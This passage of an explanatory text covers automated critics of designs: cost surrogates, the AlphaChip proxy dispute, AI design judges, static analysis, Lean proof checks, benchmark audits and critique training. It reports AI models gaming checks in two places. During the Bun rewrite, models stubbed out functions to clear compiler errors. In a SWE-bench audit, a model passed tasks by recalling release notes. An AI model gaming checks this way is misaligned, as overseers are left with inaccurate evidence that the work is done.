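Unlike the question of who should wait longest, the question of what the theatre program costs to run has a right answer. The director will eventually see it on a bill, but she has to decide before then. The critic therefore had to estimate the cost without running the program for a year. It estimated $380,000 a year, probably between $300,000 and $520,000.

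### How a critic arrives at a number

The critic first extracts features, a few measurements that it can take cheaply from the design. For the theatre program, these might be the 20 servers it needs, the 50 terabytes it stores and its 1,000 modules. The simplest way to turn them into an estimate is a parametric formula, which has a fixed form and a few adjustable coefficients:

Yearly cost = $9,000 × servers + $1,000 × terabytes + $150 × modules

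This gives $180,000 + $50,000 + $150,000 = $380,000. The first two coefficients could come from a supplier's price list. An engineer would have to fit the third, the cost of maintaining a module, to the bills for earlier programs.

A critic can also run a fast simulation, for example by sending one busy day of bookings through a simplified model of the program and scaling the result up to a year. A third option is a learned model, trained on many past designs with known costs to predict cost from a design's features. It can pick up patterns that no engineer wrote down, but it may be badly wrong about a design unlike those it was trained on. Engineers call any fast substitute for a slow calculation a surrogate.

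The error range comes from the formula's errors on past programs. Suppose an engineer tries the formula on older programs that she did not use to fit it, and nine times out of ten the real bill is between 0.79 and 1.37 times the estimate. Multiplying $380,000 by those factors gives the director's range, about $300,000 to $520,000. The less the new program resembles the old ones, the less reliable this range is. The estimate is within the director's $400,000 limit, but much of the range is above it.

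### Scoring chip layouts

Chip design has one of the best-documented cases of using a rough estimate in place of a slower one. A section of a modern chip contains macros, which are large ready-made components such as memories, and up to millions of standard cells, which are small logic gates, and each of these needs a position. The results that matter are the finished chip's speed, power use and area, and engineers learn these only after commercial software has positioned every cell and routed every wire.

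*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie et al., 2021) describes a generator that produces layouts in under six hours, which Google later named AlphaChip. It places macros one at a time on a grid and learns by reinforcement learning from a score for the finished layout.

The generator needs hundreds of thousands of scored layouts to learn well, according to *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2020), an earlier preprint on the method. The commercial software takes many hours, sometimes more than a day, to evaluate one layout. At ten hours each, 100,000 layouts would take one machine 114 years. The researchers therefore wanted a score they could compute in a few milliseconds. In slides for a chip-design conference, Groeneveld puts a whole round of placing and scoring at about one second, which is still 36,000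 times faster than ten hours.

The score is a proxy for the chip's final quality:

Proxy cost = W + λD + γC

In the proxy cost, W is the estimated wire length, D measures how densely the components are packed, and C measures congestion. Google Research's *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines congestion as the fraction of the available wiring capacity that the layout uses. The weights λ and γ set the importance of density and congestion. A lower proxy cost is better, so the generator's reward is the negative of the proxy cost. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) sets both weights to 0.5, following advice from Google engineers on the density weight. The 2020 preprint of the method treated density as a hard limit on where components could go, not as a term in the sum.

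To estimate wire length, the critic draws the smallest rectangle around all the points that a wire must connect and adds its width and height:

Length = (max x − min x + 1) + (max y − min y + 1)

A wire that joins the points (2, 3), (5, 9) and (7, 4) spans 6 columns and 7 rows of the grid, so its estimated length is 6 + 7 = 13. The critic adds up the estimates for all the wires, giving more weight to those with many endpoints. To save time, it groups millions of standard cells into a few thousand clusters and treats every wire from a cluster as if it started at the cluster's centre. It estimates congestion by averaging only the most crowded tenth of the grid. *Delving into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Songhori and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up that Goldie and Mirhoseini co-wrote, reported that such approximations save much time without significantly harming the feedback.

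No term in the formula measures speed or power. Mirhoseini and colleagues included wire length partly because it tends to correlate with both. The proxy is useful only if that correlation holds for the layouts the generator produces.

### The dispute over the proxy

Cheng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tested the proxy by running layouts through commercial software and comparing the results with the proxy scores using Kendall's rank correlation. This is the share of layout pairs that the two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no correlation.

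The group's first study, from 2023, used the Ariane processor in an old 45-nanometre manufacturing technology. A later revision used 30 layouts of the same processor in a 7-nanometre technology. "Lateness" in the table is how long after their deadlines signals arrive, which limits the chip's speed.

| Final measure | Correlation with proxy, 45 nm | Correlation with proxy, 7 nm |
|---|---|---|
| Actual wire length | 0.257 | 0.402 |
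| Power | 0.048 | 0.320 |
| Lateness of the worst signal | 0.200 | 0.051 |
| Total lateness of all signals | 0.048 | 0.090 |
| Area of standard cells | −0.010 | 0.058 |

With a correlation of 0.402, the layout with the better proxy score also has the shorter wires in about 70% of pairs. With a correlation of 0.090, it has the lower total lateness in about 55% of pairs, which is little better than chance. With only 30 layouts, correlations below about 0.25 are hard to distinguish from chance.

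Layouts with nearly equal scores can also differ greatly in quality. When Cheng and colleagues trained the generator nine times on the 7-nanometre processor, two of the resulting layouts had proxy costs of 0.964 and 0.965, but their total lateness was 355 and 164 nanoseconds, respectively.

Differences between methods can be larger. The next table compares layouts of BlackParrot, a larger processor, in the 45-nanometre technology. Simulated annealing, an old search method, makes random changes to a layout. It keeps every change that improves the score and, with some probability, one that worsens it.

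| Source of layout | Proxy cost | Actual wire length (m) | Total lateness (ns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 3,013 |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 | 1,487 |
| Commercial placement tool | 1.024 | 23.1 | 356 |
| AlphaChip, trained from scratch | 1.057 | 47.8 | 1,203 |
| RePlAce, an academic tool | 1.151 | 26.9 | 868 |
| Human experts | 1.263 | 25.9 | 322 |

The layout with the best proxy cost had the most lateness, and the one with the worst had the least. Simulated annealing and the human experts had the same estimated wire length, so the difference in their scores came entirely from density and congestion. The experts' actual wires were about 10% shorter. The proxy does better on other test cases. In the 7-nanometre version of BlackParrot, simulated annealing again had the best score, and its total lateness was less than a third of AlphaChip's, although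 the human experts and the commercial tool had even less.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied to the 2023 study in *That Chip Has Sailed*. Most of their objections concern how Cheng and colleagues ran AlphaChip. They said the team had not pre-trained it on other chips, had used 26 processes to collect experience instead of the original 512, and had stopped training too early. They also pointed out that the proxy's correlations were weak but positive for everything except area, which their own method treats as a fixed limit. They further objected that the study covered one chip in an outdated technology, for which the weights should probably be different, and that it excluded layouts with a proxy cost above 0.9.

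That cutoff probably did lower the correlations, because a measure that separates good layouts from terrible ones may still fail to rank the good ones. But a trained generator produces mostly layouts that score well on the proxy, and the proxy is least informative in that range. The supervisor may therefore be able to use it to discard bad layouts, but it may be a poor guide for choosing the best one.

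Goldie and colleagues also argued that machine learning often relies on weakly correlated proxies, as when a language model learns by guessing the next word. This is a fair defence of using the proxy for training, since random errors tend to average out over hundreds of thousands of layouts. But systematic errors do not average out in training, and random errors can still mislead a supervisor who is deciding about a single layout.

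Google judged the results by final measurements as well as the proxy. In a blind comparison in 2020, engineers used those measurements to rank layouts of 20 blocks of its TPU, an AI processor. AlphaChip beat one commercial tool by 13 to 4 with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1 with 4 ties. Google later used 10, 15 and 25 AlphaChip layouts in three generations of the TPU. These results are evidence for the whole process, including the engineers' checks, but outsiders cannot repeat the comparison because the TPU designs are confidential. *Nature*, which published the 2021 paper, investigated the criticism and added an addendum in September 2024. According to Goldie and colleagues, the journal found entirely in their favour.

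A peer-reviewed journal accepted the revised study by Cheng and colleagues in December 2025. This time they used Google's own pre-trained model, 7-nanometre test cases, 256 collection processes and twice the recommended length of training. Simulated annealing got a better proxy cost than pre-trained AlphaChip in six of nine test cases, but AlphaChip had less total lateness, also in six of nine. A better proxy cost therefore did not reliably mean a faster design. The researchers called the gap between the proxy and the real goals a "fundamental misalignment". They also wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody outside Google had published a successful reproduction of the 2021 claims as of November 2025.

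The argument over AlphaChip is therefore unsettled, but the two sides are closer in their views of the proxy than their language suggests. Both describe its correlation with final quality as weak, but they disagree about whether a weak correlation is good enough. The evidence from Cheng and colleagues is also limited, because each correlation study covers one processor in one technology.

### Rating qualities that have no formula

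Nobody can write a formula for how creative or useful a design is, so a critic for these qualities has to imitate human judgment. In *AI Judges in Design* (latest version 2026), Edwards, Tehranchi and colleagues tested vision-language models, which take images and text as input, on early design sketches. These are far smaller than a million-line program, but the tests would suit any critic that returns a rating.

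The main data set has 934 sketches of milk frothers, which two experts and three trained novices rated from 1 to 6 for creativity, uniqueness, usefulness and drawing quality. The researchers gave most models descriptions of nine sketches, each with an expert rating, then asked them to rate about 875 others. The most advanced of the five set-ups used OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering. Newer models have since overtaken it.

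Nine statistical tests compared each model with each expert, including tests of agreement on individual sketches, the average size of the differences, how similarly the two raters ranked the sketches, and how much their sets of top-rated sketches overlapped. For most tests, a model passed if its result was no more than 20% worse than the result of comparing the two experts with each other.

An ordinary significance test can miss a difference when there is too little data, so the researchers used an equivalence test to check whether the data ruled out an average difference of more than one point in either direction. They chose one point because the experts differed from one another by 1.08 points on average.

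| Quality | Tests o3 passed against Expert 1 | Tests o3 passed against Expert 2 | Range for the three novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 4 | 7 | 3 to 5 |
| Uniqueness | 7.7 | 7 | 3 to 9 |
| Drawing quality | 4.3 | 8.7 | 2 to 8 |
| Usefulness | 3.7 | 1.7 | 1 to 3.3 |

These figures are averages over three runs, out of nine tests. On creativity, o3 came closer to Expert 2 than Expert 1 did, with an average difference of 1.08 points in the first run, compared with 1.26 between the experts. But the experts barely agreed about creativity, scoring 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so matching that level of agreement is a low standard. They agreed most about usefulness, and the models and novices did worst on it. An engineering supervisor would probably care more about usefulness than creativity.

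The equivalence test is also easy to pass. In the first creativity run, one novice counted as equivalent to Expert 1 even though their ratings were essentially unrelated (rank correlation −0.02). The novice's ratings averaged 0.88 points higher, and there were enough sketches to rule out a difference of a full point. A rater who gave every sketch the expert's average score would pass too. Edwards and colleagues warn against relying on any single test for this reason.

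The model also gave higher creativity and usefulness ratings than both experts. A constant shift like this doesn't affect the ranking of the sketches, but it matters if the supervisor accepts everything that scores above 4. The researchers estimate that an expert who charges $200 an hour would charge $833 to rate 1,000 sketches. Having the expert rate nine and the older o1 model rate the rest would cost about $181. At that price, a critic like this could reasonably narrow a large set of sketches before experts review those that remain.

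### Why the cheapest-looking design costs more than its estimate

A generator can produce a hundred candidate programs, and the supervisor will be drawn to the one with the lowest estimated cost. That program will usually cost more than estimated, even if the critic's estimates are as likely to be too high as too low. An estimate can be low because the program's cost is low or because the critic underestimated it, and the lowest estimate tends to reflect some of both.

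Suppose a candidate's true yearly cost, C, is normally distributed with a mean of $100,000 and a standard deviation of $10,000. The critic's estimate is X = C + e, where the error e is independent of C and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $10,000. C, e and X are measured in thousands of dollars.

1. The variances of independent quantities add up, so the variance of X is 10² + 10² = 200 and its standard deviation is 14.14.
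2. The lowest of 100 independent normal values is on average 2.508 standard deviations below the mean. The lowest estimate therefore averages 100 − 2.508 × 14.14 = 64.5.
3. Cost and error contribute equally to the variance of X, so on average each accounts for half of any deviation from 100. In symbols, E[e | X] = (100/200)(X − 100).
4. The lowest estimate is 35.5 below the mean on average, so its average error is −17.7 and the true cost of that candidate averages 82.3.

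The supervisor expects to pay $64,500 and pays about $82,300. The gap grows with the number of candidates:

| Number of candidates | Lowest estimate, on average | True cost of that candidate, on average | Underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| 2 | $92,000 | $96,000 | $4,000 |
| 10 | $78,200 | $89,100 | $10,900 |
| 100 | $64,500 | $82,300 | $17,700 |
| 1,000 | $54,200 | $77,100 | $22,900 |

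Choosing by estimate still helps, since a random candidate would cost $100,000 on average. With perfect estimates, the cheapest of the 100 would cost $74,900. If the critic's errors had a standard deviation of $5,000 instead of $10,000, it would underestimate the cost of the candidate chosen from the 100 by about $5,600 instead of $17,700.

The error range is similarly misleading for the candidate that looks cheapest. A range of $19,600 on either side of the estimate contains the true cost of 95% of candidates, but for the cheapest-looking of 100, it does so only about 60% of the time.

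To correct the estimate, the supervisor can shrink it toward the mean:

Corrected estimate = μ + b(X − μ), where b = σ_C²/(σ_C² + σ_e²)

Here μ is the average true cost, and σ_C and σ_e are the standard deviations of the true costs and the errors. In the example b is 0.5, so an estimate of $64,500 becomes $82,300. The corrected figure is the average true cost of all candidates with that estimate, so it remains right on average even after the supervisor picks the lowest estimate. If her budget were $75,000, the original estimate would lead her to accept a program she probably can't afford.

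Shrinking every estimate by the same factor leaves their order unchanged, but the order can change when some estimates are more reliable than others. Suppose one candidate's estimated cost is $70,000, with an error of $20,000, and another's is $78,000, with an error of $5,000. The corrected estimates are $94,000 and $82,400, so the second candidate is the better choice.

The correction assumes that the supervisor knows the average cost and both standard deviations. She can measure the errors on past designs with known costs, then subtract their variance from the variance of the new estimates to get the variance of the true costs. If the critic uses the wrong server price for every candidate, all the estimates shift together, and shrinking them does not remove the mistake. The formula also assumes that errors are unrelated to true costs. It corrects too little if the candidates with the most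 hidden expenses look cheapest, which can happen when a generator trains against the critic. If the critic occasionally makes enormous errors, the very lowest estimates are even less reliable than the formula implies.

The chip proxy's weak correlations limit how much selecting layouts by its score can improve them, although it has no dollar error to correct. If the measures in the 7-nanometre study were jointly normal, picking the best-scoring of 30 layouts would give wires about 1.2 standard deviations shorter than average. Total lateness would improve by only about 0.3 standard deviations, compared with 2.0 if the layout were picked by lateness itself.

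A supervisor can also use the rough estimate to make a shortlist, then measure only the shortlisted designs. In the cost example, finding the true cost of the ten designs with the lowest estimates and choosing the cheapest would bring the average down from $82,300 to about $76,000. Measuring all 100 would bring it down to $74,900, but would take ten times the work.

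## Checks of constraints on the whole design

The director can't tell from the estimate of the theatre program's running cost whether it will stay under $400,000. Her other requirement, that no surgeon may be in two rooms at once, is either met or not. A constraint check goes through the program's million lines of code to determine whether it is met, and if it isn't, the check should also show the engineers where to start looking.

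### From a design to a verdict and a location

A test suite is the most familiar kind of check. Each test runs part of the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the one an engineer expects. One test might book a surgeon into room 1 from 9:00 to 11:00, try to book her into room 2 at 10:00, and check that the program refuses. If the program accepts the second booking, the engineer gets the name of the failed test, the expected and actual results, and usually a line number. The fault may be elsewhere, in an earlier module that produced the wrong result.

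A type checker covers every run of a program without running it, whereas a test tries one input. The checker gives each value a type, such as "number" or "date", and flags any line that uses one type where the code requires another. If one module uses local time and another uses universal time, the checker flags the lines that confuse them only if the engineers have defined the two as separate types, rather than using the single type "time" for both.

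Type checking also helps with the 499,500 pairs of modules that could conflict. The type checker compares each module with the declared types of the modules it uses, so its work grows roughly with the length of the program, not the number of pairs. But it finds only mistakes that the types can express. It can also raise false alarms, for example by rejecting a line that confuses two types but never runs.

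Chip designers use design-rule checks to test a layout against rules supplied by the manufacturer, such as the smallest gap the manufacturer can reliably produce between two wires. If the minimum gap is 40 nanometres and two wires are 35 nanometres apart, the checker reports the rule and the coordinates. Most rules concern only shapes that are close together, so the software can check a very large chip region by region. A layout that passes should be possible to manufacture, but the circuit may still compute the wrong function.

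### Replacing exact values with ranges

Engineers can also check a program for all inputs at once by tracking its values less precisely. This method, abstract interpretation, comes from work by the computer scientists Patrick and Radhia Cousot in the 1970s. The checker works through the program with a description of many possible values, such as a range, in place of a single value. To subtract one range from another, it uses the rule

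[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

When a checker subtracts one range from another, the smallest possible result is the smallest first number minus the largest second number, and the largest is the largest first number minus the smallest second number. For y = x − x, with x between 0 and 10, this rule gives [0 − 10, 10 − 0] = [−10, 10], although y is always 0. The result is too wide because the checker recorded the range of x but not that both x's are the same number.

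If the specification requires that y never exceed 5, the check fails and raises a false alarm. It can't wrongly pass a design, because the computed range contains every value that y can take. If the whole range is within the limit, every actual value is too. Computer scientists call such an analysis sound. Passing a sound analysis guarantees that the design meets the constraint, but failing it shows only a possible flaw. With a test suite, a failure shows a definite flaw if the test itself is right, while a pass is only evidence that the design is correct.

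The guarantee covers only the property and the behaviour that the checker models. A checker that assumes ideal arithmetic can miss errors that occur when a number becomes too large for the computer to store. The guarantee also does not cover inputs outside the assumed range.

The same method can check a day's schedule for double bookings. Suppose the checker records only a surgeon's first start and last finish in each room. She operates in room 1 from 8:00 to 10:00 and from 14:00 to 16:00, and in room 2 from 11:00 to 13:00. The checker treats her as busy in room 1 from 8:00 to 16:00, which overlaps with her time in room 2, so it raises a false alarm. It never misses a real double booking, since two operations that overlap always produce overlapping ranges.

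A failed check can show which detail the abstraction lacks. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement uses this in a loop:

1. The checker tests the design with a coarse abstraction. If the design passes, the property holds and the loop ends.
2. If it fails, the checker extracts a case that would break the requirement. For y to exceed 5, for example, the first x could be 10 and the second 0.
3. It tries this case on the actual design. If the case can happen, the flaw is real, and the case shows the engineers how to reproduce it.
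4. If the case cannot happen, the checker finds the missing detail that made it look possible, adds the detail to the abstraction and starts again.

In the example, a checker that records the missing detail, that both x's are the same number, finds at once that y = 0. A checker could also split the range of x into [0, 5] and [5, 10] and treat each half separately. It then finds that y is between −5 and 5 in both halves, which proves that y never exceeds 5. With n equal pieces, the result is [−10/n, 10/n]. Ten pieces are enough to prove that y never exceeds 1, but no number of pieces is enough to prove that y is exactly 0. For the surgeon, splitting the day at noon removes the false alarm, because her hours in the two rooms don't overlap in either half.

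More detail makes a check slower, and the loop may never end. No algorithm can settle every question of this kind for every program. False alarms also take up the engineers' time. If each of the theatre program's 1,000 modules produced ten false alarms, at five minutes per alarm, the engineers would spend over 830 hours dismissing them, about 40% of the time needed to read the whole program.

### Checking a language model's plans

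Checks can also guide a generator while it is still working. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, proposed pairing a language model that suggests plans with outside critics that check them. In their framework, a plan goes through the following loop:

- The model receives a problem and proposes a plan. Other software, possibly also a language model, translates the plan into the form each critic needs, such as a timeline.
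- "Hard" critics check correctness, including whether the conditions for each action hold when it begins, whether the times fit together and whether there are enough resources. One of them could be VAL, an existing program that checks plans against a formal description of the possible actions.
- "Soft" critics assess style or the user's preferences, and they may be language models.
- A controller combines the objections and sends them back to the model, which tries again. A plan leaves the loop only when every hard critic accepts it.

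A critic can reject the plan without giving a reason, name one error, or list every error. Experts help describe each field once, and users help clarify each new problem, but nobody has to take part in every round.

The accepted plans are only as reliable as the hard critics. If the formal description omits a patient's need for a bed after surgery, the critic will accept a plan that doesn't provide one. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a language model could help write these descriptions, so experts have to review them carefully. The loop also doesn't guarantee that the model will find an acceptable plan.

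To support their claim that language models can't check plans themselves, the researchers cited tests of GPT-4, a model from 2023. Only about 12% of its plans could run without errors and reach their goals. In another test, GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points had the same colour. It was no better at checking solutions than at finding them. When it criticized its own answers over several rounds, its results got worse because it failed to recognize correct colourings and moved on to wrong ones.

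### A million lines of code in 11 days

Language models have since become useful critics in at least one large project, which used a similar loop. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 copies of a Claude model at a time were used to translate Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Jarred Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

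The original had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. The translation took 11 days in May 2026 and added 1,009,272 lines, about as many as the theatre program has. Sumner read much of the code alongside the original and relied on other checks for the rest.

| Check | What it covered | What a pass left open |
|---|---|---|
| Rust compiler | Types throughout the program, and memory use in most of it | Whether the program did the right thing, and memory errors in "unsafe" code |
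| Test suite | 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million individual checks on one Linux system | Inputs and settings that no test tried |
| Model reviewers | Changes to the code, with at least two reviewers for each author | Flaws that all the reviewers missed |

A compiler turns source code into a program that a computer can run. Rust's compiler is also an unusually strict checker, because it rejects much of the code that would use memory after releasing it. It can't verify all memory operations in blocks marked "unsafe", which contain about 4% of the new code.

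After the first draft, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the models divided by component and worked through. Next was the test suite, which was written in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests could be run on the old and new versions. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, and merged the new version once it passed all of them on every platform.

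At one stage, the models got rid of compiler errors by replacing functions with stubs, which are placeholders that compile but don't do what the functions were meant to do. Sumner told the model reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

The reviewers also caught errors in code that compiled. In one case, the new code freed memory that a C library was still using. This is evidence against the claim that language models cannot check work, at least for newer models and for code. But Sumner doesn't report what share of the flaws the reviewers missed, so their approval doesn't provide the guarantee that Kambhampati and colleagues wanted from hard critics.

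The translation introduced 19 known regressions (faults that the old version did not have), which Sumner's team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a necessary step was inside a type of Rust assertion that runs in the debugging version but is removed by the compiler from the released one. In another, the models left a placeholder value of 64 where the original had 2,048. This reduced the number of long filenames that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that some real projects exceeded but evidently no test did.

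In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026), the creator of Zig, asked why a test suite that had missed so many bugs in the old code should be good enough for a million new lines that he describes as unreviewed. By Sumner's own count, the new version fixes 128 bugs that are still present in the last Zig version. His team tested that version with the same suite, so a program can pass these tests and still contain more than a hundred bugs.

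The objection is weaker for a translation than for a new program, because the tests mainly had to show that the new version behaved like the old one. Rust's compiler rules out many of the memory errors that the tests had missed, and some of the code was also reviewed. Both men have an interest in the outcome, since Sumner's employer sells the model and Kelley leads the language Sumner abandoned.

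The Rust version of Bun has worked well in use so far. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has included it since June 2026, and Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his installed copy. According to Sumner, hardly anyone noticed the change. After the merge, the team began running Bun's parsers on automatically generated inputs. A hundred billion runs led to about 15 proposed fixes, so the earlier checks had not found everything.

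### What a proof check settles

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, many of them with proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A mathematician who read one manuscript every working day would take almost three years to finish, and research proofs often take much longer than a day to read. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes a set of research-level problems whose proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

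Lean replaces much of this review with a constraint check. Someone has to write the theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and earlier theorems. The kernel is a type checker that treats the theorem as a type and the proof as a value of that type. If a step fails, Lean reports the line where it failed.

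The author of a proof doesn't have to be reliable, because a wrong proof fails the check no matter who wrote it. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a draft by the AI safety researcher davidad that he now calls largely outdated, proposes a similar separation for AI systems that act in the world. AI would help search for a proof in a way that affects only how much computation the check takes, never its correctness.

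A Lean file can use the word "sorry" in place of an unproved step, and Lean accepts it with a warning. An earlier release, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026), presented results that solved or made substantial progress on long-standing problems. People prepared the manuscripts with an OpenAI model, which then translated each argument into Lean, according to an OpenAI statement quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Quartz (2026) reported that the manuscript had 249 pages and that the Lean files contained no "sorry". A careful reader would check for added axioms as well as for "sorry", because an added axiom could assume the very thing to be proved.

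When a proof passes and has no such gaps, the formal statement follows from its axioms and definitions, but it may still differ from the claim in the manuscript. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. Lean will accept a proof that a − b is at least 0 for all natural numbers a and b. If the manuscript makes that claim about all integers, the claim is false even though the proof is valid.

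A statement can also be true only because nothing satisfies its assumptions. For example, every number greater than 5 and less than 3 is prime, since there are no such numbers, and Lean would accept a proof of this too. In a real theorem, the contradiction could be spread over a dozen technical assumptions and be much harder to notice.

Someone has to read the formal statement and every definition it uses. The main saving is that these are usually much shorter than the proof, but they may still be hard to judge. One objection davidad expects is that people are bad at evaluating formal statements, even ones only a few hundred lines long. He hopes that compact definitions, code review and AI assistants will help, but warns that reading a language model's output is no substitute for understanding the statement. Manuscripts without a Lean proof still need expert review of the whole argument,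 and no proof check can determine whether a theorem is new or important.

Engineers could also try to prove that the theatre program never double-books a surgeon. They would need formal definitions of surgeons, rooms and bookings, and the proof would protect patients only if those definitions matched what happens in the hospitals.

### When the specification is wrong

The director's requirement that no surgeon be in two rooms at once allows a surgeon to finish an operation at one hospital at 10:00 and start another across the city at 10:00. A program that schedules her this way can pass the tests and the range analysis, and engineers could even prove that it meets the requirement. The director meant that surgeons must also have time to get to their operations, but nobody wrote that down.

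Audits of coding benchmarks show how often such gaps remain even after experts have tried to remove them. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a problem's description and the project's code, and hidden tests check its solution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

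| Fault | Share of audited problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions |
| Tests demand unstated features | 18.8% | The description covers one fault, but the tests cover three |
| Other faults | 5.1% | |

In the first example, a correct solution fails if it gives the function any other name. The faulty problems make up about 16% of the full benchmark, and the true share may be higher because the audit didn't cover the other 362 problems. Passes can be misleading too. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's later release notes.

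OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher counted 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers counted 249. Some tests were too strict, and others let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers identified letting incomplete solutions pass as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the first review. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least a tenth of all tasks must be broken ones that the models passed. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation.

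Even fair tests can leave out much of what people want from code. METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, first examined this in a small study, *Research Update* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and its code passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its solutions. Four had passed the tests, but none of the 15 was ready to use. All four passing solutions lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one did not do its main job correctly. The reviewers estimated that the four would take an average of 26 minutes each to repair, compared with an average of 1.3 hours for the original developers to do a task from scratch.

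METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is a larger study in which four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models for three projects. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and would have accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68 to allow for disagreement between maintainers. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below their pass rate on the tests, and about half of the changes that passed were not acceptable. Some only had poor style, but others broke other parts of the program or did not solve the problem.

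The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models may do better. The result concerns the tests, which did not check for many things that maintainers cared about. METR does not claim that the models could not write acceptable code.

METR's results seem to conflict with OpenAI's audit on how often tests reject acceptable changes. Maintainers also reviewed changes that had failed the tests, and they would have accepted a rejected change in only one of 27 problems. OpenAI had chosen problems that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are likely to be common, while METR's sample included weaker models, which often fail because their code is wrong. With 27 problems, the true rate could also be as high as about 19%.

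If half of the changes that pass the tests are unacceptable, merging them all without further review is worthwhile only when a bad change does less harm than a good one does good. That may be true if the usual fault is clumsy style, but probably not if bad changes often break other parts of the program.

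## Critics that describe flaws in words

A critic can describe a flaw in words, much as a maintainer can usually explain in a sentence or two why they turned down a change that passed every test. The hospital director's requirements didn't mention anaesthetists, so no constraint check looked for the one who stays booked after a cancelled operation. A critic could report that flaw because critics aren't limited to a list of properties that someone wrote down. But the critique may be wrong, and the critic may miss other flaws.

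### How a language model learns to criticize

Most large language models will criticize a program if a user asks them to. To make the critiques more accurate and useful, developers train the model in four steps:

1. They collect outputs with known flaws. Some of these flaws arose naturally and somebody later found them. Programmers insert others on purpose. For example, a programmer could take a working module, delete the line that frees the anaesthetist, and write down what is now wrong.
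2. The model writes several critiques of each output.
3. People, or another model, rate the critiques. A critique that identifies the missing line gets a high rating. One that only complains about variable names gets a low rating, and so does one that reports a flaw that isn't there.
4. The developers train the model on the ratings. They can have it imitate the best critiques. Alternatively, they can train a reward model on the ratings and use its predictions as the critic's reward.

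The written description of the flaw matters in step 3. Without it, raters have to work out for themselves whether an obscure complaint is correct, and they may not notice when a critique leaves out the most serious problem.

Two studies at OpenAI developed much of this method. Jan Leike, who had helped to propose recursive reward modeling in 2018, worked on both.

### Finding flaws in summaries, 2022

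*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a model's critiques help people find flaws they would otherwise miss. The critiques were of short summaries of one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. The model learned to write critiques by imitating human examples, without reinforcement learning. It also learned to estimate whether a summary had flaws and whether a critique was helpful.

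For each question, the researchers used three summaries. The model wrote one, and a person wrote the other two, one honestly and one with a deliberate flaw that was hard to detect. Different reviewers criticized each summary with and without help, which made six conditions. Those with help saw up to eight of the model's critiques and could adopt, edit or ignore them.

| Result | Without help | With help |
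|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries in which reviewers found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model-written summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Deliberate flaws that reviewers found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of those critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |

Reviewers with the model's help wrote about 50% more critiques, though most of the additional ones concerned minor flaws. The result for deliberate flaws is the most convincing, because the person who wrote each misleading summary knew what was wrong with it and could check whether the reviewer had found it. Without this check, the reviewers' extra critiques could have come from accepting whatever the model suggested. Even with help, reviewers missed more than half of the deliberate flaws. The task was also fairly easy, taking people about ten minutes at most, so the study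 provides little evidence about designs that nobody can read.

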